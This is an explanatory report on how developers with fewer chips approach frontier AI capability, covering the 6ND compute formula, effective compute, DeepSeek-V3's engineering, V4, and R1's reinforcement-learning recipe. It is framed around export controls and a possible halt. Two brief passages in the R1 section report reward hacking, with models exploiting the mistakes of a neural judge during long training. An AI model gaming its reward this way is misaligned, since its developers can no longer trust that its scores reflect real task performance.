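# Catching up in AI with fewer chips: training efficiency, distillation and open weights

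## Training compute, efficiency and the question a halt raises

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the companies with the most chips have usually reached each new level of capability first. But developers with far fewer chips have stayed close behind. The best known is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) came close to the best American models on several tests with a fraction of the computing power. In 2025 Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. In this report, a follower is a developer in that position, with roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and the frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given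 date.

Governments care about the size of this handicap because they can stop chips, which are physical goods, at a border. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions, which officials tightened a year later, are meant to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. The United States has since loosened some rules and tightened others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. In November the Commerce Department restricted sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms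 embargoes, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

A halt, meaning an agreement by some or all states to stop training more capable general AI systems, would depend much more heavily on limiting the supply of chips. If some states stop frontier development, how far can everyone else get with fewer chips? Part of the answer is arithmetic, which requires defining a few terms.

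### What training produces

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these numbers whenever the network makes a mistake. The finished model is in effect a very large file of weights, so anyone with the file and enough chips can run it, even if someone else paid for the training.

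*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. The first, pretraining, is usually the largest. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. For a language model, the examples are mostly text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to predict each next token. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining.

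Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Part of it continues the same kind of training on a smaller scale, with carefully chosen examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs. Developers have used this kind of reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

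Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 AI improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came mostly from larger pretraining runs. They also say post-training needs only moderate compute. If that lasts, it helps developers with fewer chips catch up, but the compute needed for reinforcement learning may not stay moderate as developers do more of it.

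### Counting the operations

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication or one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a simple method of estimating compute that has since become standard.

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight. Training also needs a backward pass, a calculation of how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows why this costs twice as much: for every matrix multiplication on the way forward, there are two on the way back, one to find the correction to the weights and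 one to pass the error signal down to the layer below. So each weight costs two operations forward and four backward, for every token of training text:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10²², FLOP.

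Running the model (inference) needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2N FLOP per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. The training run used as much compute as three billion such answers, a total that a hundred million users reach with thirty questions each. A shortage of chips therefore limits both training and serving customers, and reasoning models make the second problem worse because their answers are so long.

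The word "active" matters for models such as DeepSeek-V3 that use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of such a network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore uses a small share of the model's many weights, and only that share counts toward N.

This rough formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The omission is usually harmless. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that in a typical large model, attention takes more compute than everything else only in texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. Researchers still rely on the factor of six, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies it with an added term for text length. The formula fails more seriously for designs that do not run every layer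 on every token, such as the one in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), where a whole module runs once per chunk of text. The developers of that design count the operations directly.

A bigger limitation of the formula is that it covers only one run, while developers also need compute for the experiments that precede it, many of which fail. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on them than on final training runs, despite being short of compute. Lin and Heim make the same point in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), comparing training a model to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on one. The compute for a final run is therefore the minimum a developer needs, and the total may be much higher.

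### Efficiency and effective compute

Two developers with the same chips can end up with very different models. Better algorithms, cleaner or better-chosen data and better engineering all reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Training efficiency measures how little compute that takes. Multiply it by the chips' actual output and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × training efficiency

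Efficiency here is measured relative to a fixed date. Suppose a developer in 2026 needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a capability level that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods. Its efficiency is 3 relative to 2025, and its 10²⁴ FLOP count as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the developer can use this gain to reach the old capability with a third of the compute, or a higher capability with the same compute.

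The idea goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much less compute it took to train the models of 2018 than it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to match them. Nobody scaled up the 2012 models that far, so the comparison rests on extrapolation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is defined against a particular measure of performance, so a developer may have gained tenfold on mathematics problems and very little on general knowledge. A single multiplier is also accurate only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt this: some important improvements save more at larger scale, which would favour whoever has the most chips.

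Effective compute is still the right measure to use, because it combines chips and training efficiency in a single quantity. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips needs ten times the leader's training efficiency to match its effective compute.

### Three things "catching up" can mean

Arguments about whether chips matter often go wrong because the two sides have goals of very different difficulty in mind. One side is talking about matching an old level of capability, and the other about keeping pace with an advancing frontier or overtaking it.

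Matching a level the leader has already reached is the easiest way to catch up. Suppose the leader has 10 units of physical compute and the follower has 1, both use equally good methods, and training efficiency triples every year. With no new chips, the follower's effective compute grows from 1 to 3, 9 and then 27 over three years. Shortly after the second year, it passes the 10 units the leader started with. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect, meaning that a given level of performance gets cheaper until many more developers can afford it. In their example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware got cheaper and methods improved.

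The leader uses the better methods too, so its effective compute goes from 10 to 90 in the same two years, and the ratio between the two is still ten to one. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect, and it is why falling costs alone do not close the gap. The follower therefore trails by a constant lag. Its length in years is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effective compute. For a tenfold gap and threefold growth, that is 2.1 years. If both developers also quadruple their physical compute each year, about the pace that Pilz and colleagues cite for the largest training runs since 2010, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the same tenfold gap is a lag of only eleven months.

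A follower can stay less than a year behind, year after year, without reducing its chip shortage. A short lag is to be expected when the whole field is moving fast, so it is weak evidence that chips do not matter. To stay that close, the follower also has to keep adding chips as fast as the leader does, which export controls are supposed to prevent.

Overtaking a leader that has ten times the compute is much harder, because the follower must be more than ten times as efficient. It therefore needs improvements that the leader lacks or cannot use. Epoch AI applies this test to any proposed way to catch up, since a trick that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. The main exception is a task with a ceiling on performance. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and after that more compute barely improved the leaders' results while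 everyone else caught up. Saturated tests can similarly make a follower look level with the leader when it is not.

A halt by the leaders would not by itself stop other developers, but it would change which of these goals matters. If the leader stops at 10 units, the follower only has to reach that fixed level. On the assumptions above, it gets there in about two years with the chips it already has, or in eleven months if it can keep quadrupling them. Limiting chips therefore delays the follower by a little over a year in this example.

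The weak point in the example is the assumption that efficiency would keep tripling. Leaders produce a good part of the improvement, and it reaches followers through published research, staff who change employers and the released models themselves. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, therefore distinguishes progress in catching up from progress at the frontier. It argues that catching up can go faster, partly because followers can train on data generated by a stronger model, and partly because one developer's success shows the others what is possible. If the leader built no further models, both advantages would run out once followers reached its level, because they would then be at the frontier themselves, with nobody ahead to learn from.

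### How a follower makes up the difference

A developer short of chips has four ways to catch up. The first is to train more efficiently through its own engineering and research, as DeepSeek did with V3. Of the approaches Epoch AI considers, only this one offers a chance of overtaking the frontier, although the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. The second is to reproduce a method that someone else has already shown to work. The main example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 within months. How much these two methods achieved depends on how many chips the Chinese developers actually had and how fast efficiency was improving for everyone.

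Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can be very cheap, and it works even when the teacher's weights are secret, since training uses only the teacher's outputs. But because it requires a stronger model, it cannot directly advance the frontier, as Bengio and colleagues observe.

The last channel is open weights, where a developer publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. A follower that starts from those parameters skips pretraining. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are published, so a halt would leave every model already released this way available for use and further training.

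## DeepSeek-V3: how one training run was made cheap

DeepSeek has documented its engineering in unusual detail. In December 2024 it published the weights of V3 together with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model's design and gives the hours of chip time used to train it. The final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about eight weeks. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time.

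The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 that complies with American export rules. It does the arithmetic of AI training just as fast, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) on the hardware side of the run. Much of V3's engineering deals with those slow links, but the largest saving came from doing less arithmetic.

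### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, 5.5%, for any one token. In all but the first three of its 61 layers, the part that processes each token separately consists of 257 experts. One handles every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

This reduces the work per token roughly tenfold compared with a large dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Including attention, Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion operations to train V3 on one token, and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The parameters left idle for one token still hold knowledge that other tokens need. Alibaba trained its dense Qwen2.5 72B on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, more than twice as much as V3. V3's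 base model still scores higher on most of DeepSeek's tests.

A mixture of experts needs a lot of memory because every expert has to be kept on some chip, even if most tokens never use it. V3's weights fill about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Storing them takes sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and other working data. The design therefore saves chip time but not memory, so a developer with only a handful of chips gains little from it.

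If the router sends most of the text to a few experts, the chips holding them become a bottleneck while other chips wait, and the rarely used experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because it pulls the weights away from predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small positive or negative number that counts only when the router chooses experts. After each training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

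DeepSeek tested the new method on a model with 229 billion parameters. Compared with the usual penalty, it raised the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3 and on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The method adds almost no computation, so it offers a modest gain in training efficiency with almost no downside.

### Compressed attention memory

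The model compares each new token with the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating everything, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. This KV cache grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory during long answers. V3 makes these comparisons in 128 parallel "heads" per layer. If each head stored its own key and value, with 128 numbers each, every token would add 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per layer.

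Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its earlier model V2, stores a single compressed list of 512 numbers instead of the keys and values of all heads, which the model reconstructs from that list. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. The total is 576 numbers per layer, so with 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up about 70 kilobytes. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values, needs 516 kilobytes per token. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 gigabytes and Llama needs 66.

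In return, the model must do extra multiplications to expand the compressed list, and the compression may lose some detail. DeepSeek concluded from its experience with V2 that quality did not suffer.

Compressed attention did little to lower the cost of pretraining, because the KV cache matters mainly when a model is generating text. But compressing the cache lets each chip serve more users at once, and it makes reinforcement learning cheaper, since the model has to generate enormous numbers of attempts.

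### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers had mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can in theory multiply twice as fast. They also take up half as much memory and half as much capacity on the links between chips. But they are less precise. V3's format uses one bit for the sign, four for the magnitude and three for the digits, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%.

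Most of these small errors average out, but unusually large values cause more trouble. The standard practice is to rescale a whole matrix so that its largest entry just fits the format, but a single outlier can then shrink the small entries towards zero. DeepSeek rescales much smaller groups separately, so an outlier affects only its own group. It groups the intermediate results that pass between layers 128 at a time, and the weights in blocks of 128 by 128.

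When the H800 adds up products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. V3's software therefore moves the partial sum into a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products.

All this took a lot of low-level programming, and the conversions use up some of the time that the faster multiplications save. DeepSeek also kept the sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at higher precision, along with a master copy of the weights. To check the effect on quality, it trained models with about 16 and 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens each. The training error with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. According to Zhao and colleagues, no large open model before V3 had used 8-bit training.

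### Predicting two tokens at once

V3 learns to predict the next token and, using a small extra module, the one after it, so it learns from two predictions at each position in the text instead of one. DeepSeek tested this by training a 229-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without the module. With the module, the programming score rose from 44.5 to 53.7 and school mathematics from 72.3 to 74.0, but general knowledge fell from 67.5 to 66.6.

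The module consists of one additional layer and shares its largest components with the main model. Its size suggests that it adds a few percent to the training compute. DeepSeek can remove the module after training without making the main model worse, or keep it to generate text faster. If kept, the module predicts a token ahead, and the main model checks the prediction while producing its own next token. The predictions are right 85–90% of the time, which makes V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

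### Scheduling around slow links

A mixture of experts creates heavy traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, and each token's data has to travel to its eight experts and back in every one of these layers. H800s in the same server exchange data at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, but each chip has only 50 gigabytes per second between servers. If DeepSeek had not addressed this, V3 would have spent about as much time moving data as computing, leaving the chips idle about half the time.

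DeepSeek reduced the traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four servers. The token's data crosses the slow connection once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it on to the right chips. The router therefore can't always choose the best eight experts, since they may be spread over more than four servers.

The chips exchange the remaining data while they compute. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs a small batch of data on its forward pass with another on its backward pass, and alternates their steps so that the chips process one batch while the other's data is in transit. It also feeds in batches from both ends of the chain of chips, which shortens the idle periods at the start and end of each training step. Zhao and colleagues still measured about 2 seconds of idle time in each 20-second step.

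DualPipe requires two copies of the model's parameters. Communication also occupies 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15%, which could otherwise do arithmetic. DeepSeek had to give up tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual matrices across chips, because it depends on the links that Nvidia had slowed down. Meta split its matrices eight ways to train Llama 3.1 405B. Without tensor parallelism, DeepSeek had to free up memory by other means, such as discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later.

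### Do the reported hours add up?

The formula from the previous section gives V3's pretraining compute:

C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the compute by this time gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 35% of the H800's peak speed of about 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers.

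Zhao and colleagues measured a slightly higher speed during training, 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the peak. The difference comes from attention, which the simple formula leaves out. Using their figure of 250 billion operations per token raises total compute to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the calculated speed to 386 trillion operations per second, almost exactly what they measured.

Both sets of numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match does not prove that the company told the truth, but it does show that the reported run is plausible. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38–43% of its chips' peak speed with Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can count V3's parameters in the published weights, so the number of training tokens is the main figure that outsiders have to take on trust.

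These percentages slightly overstate how fully DeepSeek used its chips. An H800's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so V3's training reached only about a fifth of the chip's 8-bit peak. Meta got the same speed per chip with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling allowed a model with much heavier traffic between chips, running on chips with slower links, to match the speed of a simpler model on unrestricted chips. The cut in link speed did little to hinder training by a developer with engineers this skilled.

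### The comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips and released it in July 2024, five months before V3. Training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, by Meta's count, 30.84 million GPU-hours. V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, about one-eleventh as many.

Nearly all of that difference comes from the mixture of experts. Llama uses 405 billion parameters for each token, 10.9 times V3's 37 billion. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, with Meta's compute figure implying 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama. The average speed per chip was also almost identical. Dividing Meta's compute by its GPU-hours gives 342 trillion operations per second for Llama.

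DeepSeek ran the V3 and Llama base models through the same tests, and V3, the cheaper of the two, won most of them, often clearly. It scored 61.6 against 49.0 on competition mathematics and 65.2 against 54.9 on programming. Llama did better on some tests of reading comprehension. It was also very slightly better at predicting text from the Pile, a large and varied collection, needing 0.542 bits per byte where V3 needed 0.548. Pretraining directly improves prediction, so this may be the fairest single comparison of the two runs, and it is nearly a tie. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which probably explains part of V3's lead in those subjects.

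An elevenfold saving at equal or better quality would make up for a follower's whole shortage of chips if the leader trained the way Meta did. That assumption is doubtful, because mixtures of experts had been published years before V3 and nothing prevented a richer company from using one. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the compute behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders cannot calculate the same ratio for them. The comparison shows how far DeepSeek was ahead of Meta's dense design, but its lead over the most efficient American developers was probably much smaller, if it had one at all.

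### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for costing $5.6 million. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gets this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.576 million. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of it, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for only $10,000.

DeepSeek says the sum leaves out earlier research and experiments. The same report describes some of those experiments in enough detail to estimate their compute. DeepSeek tested its load balancing, two-token prediction and 8-bit arithmetic by training models of two sizes with and without each technique. By the 6ND formula, these runs took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the compute for V3. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each technique extensively on small models before a little tuning at large scale,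 which kept such experiments affordable. But the estimate covers only three ideas that succeeded, and the ones that failed also cost money.

The figure is hours multiplied by a rental price, so it excludes salaries and spending on data. It also excludes most of the upfront cost of the chips, because eight weeks of rent would recover only a small part of it. Hardware for a cluster of this size costs far more than $5.6 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their network design costs $4,390 per chip, which comes to about $9 million for the switches and cables alone in a 2,048-chip cluster. The total number of chips DeepSeek owned is disputed.

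The $10,000 for post-training may also be incomplete. DeepSeek trained V3 to reason partly with examples generated by an early version of R1, and its cost table has no separate line for developing that model. The table would also leave out the cost of producing any data that came from other companies' models.

The figure is still useful as an estimate of what it would cost to train V3 again. A developer who has the report can skip many of the experiments, and at $2 per GPU-hour would pay about $5.6 million, plus the wages of engineers able to write the software. DeepSeek certainly spent much more in total to develop V3, but the cost of repeating the run is arguably more relevant for judging what a follower could do during a halt.

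### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek kept V3's basic design for more than a year. R1 and the V3.1 and V3.2 updates all used it, and V4 was the company's first new architecture since, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The main architectural change in between reduced the computation needed to process long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small scoring module that rates how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, so that the model applies full attention only to the highest-rated tokens. The module still scores every earlier token, but uses much less computation than full attention would. DeepSeek added it by training an existing model further, so it didn't need a new pretraining run.

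V4 comes in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the final version of V4-Pro in August. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula, except Llama's, which Meta published.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
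| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The biggest documented savings are again in running the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two alternating kinds of attention layer. One kind merges every four tokens into a single entry and then, in V4-Pro, reads only the 1,024 most relevant entries. The other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the resulting entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind selects its 1,024 entries from 250,000, and the second reads about 7,800. Compression loses detail, so every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token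 and a tenth of its memory for the KV cache.

DeepSeek also switched to a new optimizer, the procedure that turns the error signal into changes to the weights. With the new one, Muon, the model learns faster, but each update takes more calculation. DeepSeek also widened the connections between the layers, which improves the model but slows the main part of each training step by 6.7%. In post-training, it reduced the experts' weights to 4 bits each. This saves memory, although today's chips multiply 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones.

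V4-Flash comes closest to showing how much more efficient training became. Its base model beats V3.2's on 17 of the 24 tests that DeepSeek reports, with about a quarter less compute than V3's pretraining, though it is worse on some mathematics and programming tests. This gain, which seems small for sixteen months of work, understates the progress by an amount that is hard to determine, because DeepSeek was not trying to match V3.2 with the least training compute. It trained a much smaller model, with about a third of V3's active parameters, on twice as much text. That approach takes more training compute to reach the same performance but reduces the compute needed for each answer.

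Training at the new scale was also less stable. V3's run finished without a rollback to an earlier state, but V4's had sudden jumps in the training error, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It remedied this by capping those values and by choosing experts with a slightly older version of the weights. The second remedy slows training by about 20% while it is active, so the software switches it on only after a jump. DeepSeek admits it does not fully understand why the remedies work. A follower copying this design would have to be prepared for similar instability and for the cost of finding its own fixes.

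V4-Pro took about three times as much pretraining compute as V3. At V3's speed per chip, that would be 7.9 million H800 hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The true total is higher because DeepSeek also trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then combined their skills in the final model. V4-Pro's pretraining still used only a quarter of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

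Tripling in sixteen months is a little over twofold growth a year. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, or about sixfold every sixteen months. If the leaders kept up that pace, DeepSeek fell further behind them in compute between V3 and V4, yet the company still estimated that V4-Pro was only three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Either its training efficiency improved faster than the leaders', or other channels made up the difference.

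## DeepSeek-R1: reproducing a method already shown to work

V3 was cheap mainly because of DeepSeek's own engineering. With R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, DeepSeek also benefited from OpenAI's work. OpenAI had announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, showing competitors that the kind of training behind it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek had applied that kind of training to V3's base model and matched o1 in mathematics.

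OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. The model's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the compute. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observers guessed that OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step solutions written by people.

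### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, from V3's base model, which could only continue text, and skipped the usual step of training it to imitate good answers. DeepSeek told the model in a short prompt to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. Software scored each attempt by fixed rules, such as whether the final answer was right or the code passed tests. The model also earned a reward for using the markers properly, but the score did not depend on how it reasoned.

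DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network as the judge because it had found that models in long training runs learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but they only work where software can check the answer, so DeepSeek left out even mathematical proofs.

In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. The answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model increasingly checked and revised its own work. Some of the late improvement came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when accuracy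 jumped.

Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning even if the base model has seen no examples from an earlier reasoning model. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that data ends in July 2024, two months before o1 appeared, so it can't have included o1's reasoning. DeepSeek also tried the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned in the usual way. The allegation that DeepSeek also deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, if true, wouldn't change this conclusion.

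### Scoring answers against their group

The training algorithm has to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how the weights change. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right, each correct attempt gets only 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A correct attempt therefore has a larger effect on the model when few of the other attempts succeed.

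The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Increasing the first term makes good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely. Clipping removes any benefit from raising ρᵢ above 1 + ε for a good attempt or lowering it below 1 − ε for a bad one, which prevents a single batch from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek kept the penalty weight β small, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

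The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is difficult because the answer may correct a mistake and change direction a thousand tokens later. GRPO uses the group average instead, which reduces the number of models in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But it needs many attempts per question.

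In DeepSeek's comparison on a small model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO saves memory and tuning effort, but it probably wasn't essential to R1's success. It also wasn't a response to o1, since DeepSeek had published it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

The formula also shows why the method needs a good base model. If all attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 93% of the time, compared with 15% of the time for a model with a 1% chance. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters showed no real improvement on the AIME, as their answers got longer but also more repetitive, while models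 with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B improved too, so skill at the task probably matters more than size. A follower can't use this method until it has trained or downloaded a strong base model.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, presented these stages as a recipe for others to follow.

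DeepSeek first collected a few thousand correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and trained the V3 base model on them. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and trained a fresh copy of the V3 base model on the combined set. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. The rewards in this stage came partly from neural networks that scored the answers, but DeepSeek used these networks only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

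In the table, the Codeforces column gives the model's rating in programming contests, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | A few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
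| R1 after stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The first stage made the model more pleasant to use but worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper published in Nature, attributes this to the small number of examples. After all four stages, R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and slightly lower on a test of graduate-level science. The extra work mostly improved programming and general usefulness.

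### The cost of the reasoning stage

DeepSeek reports using 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create the training examples and 41,000 for R1. At the $2 an hour rent assumed for V3, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, both on 512 H800 chips, which is less than two weeks altogether.

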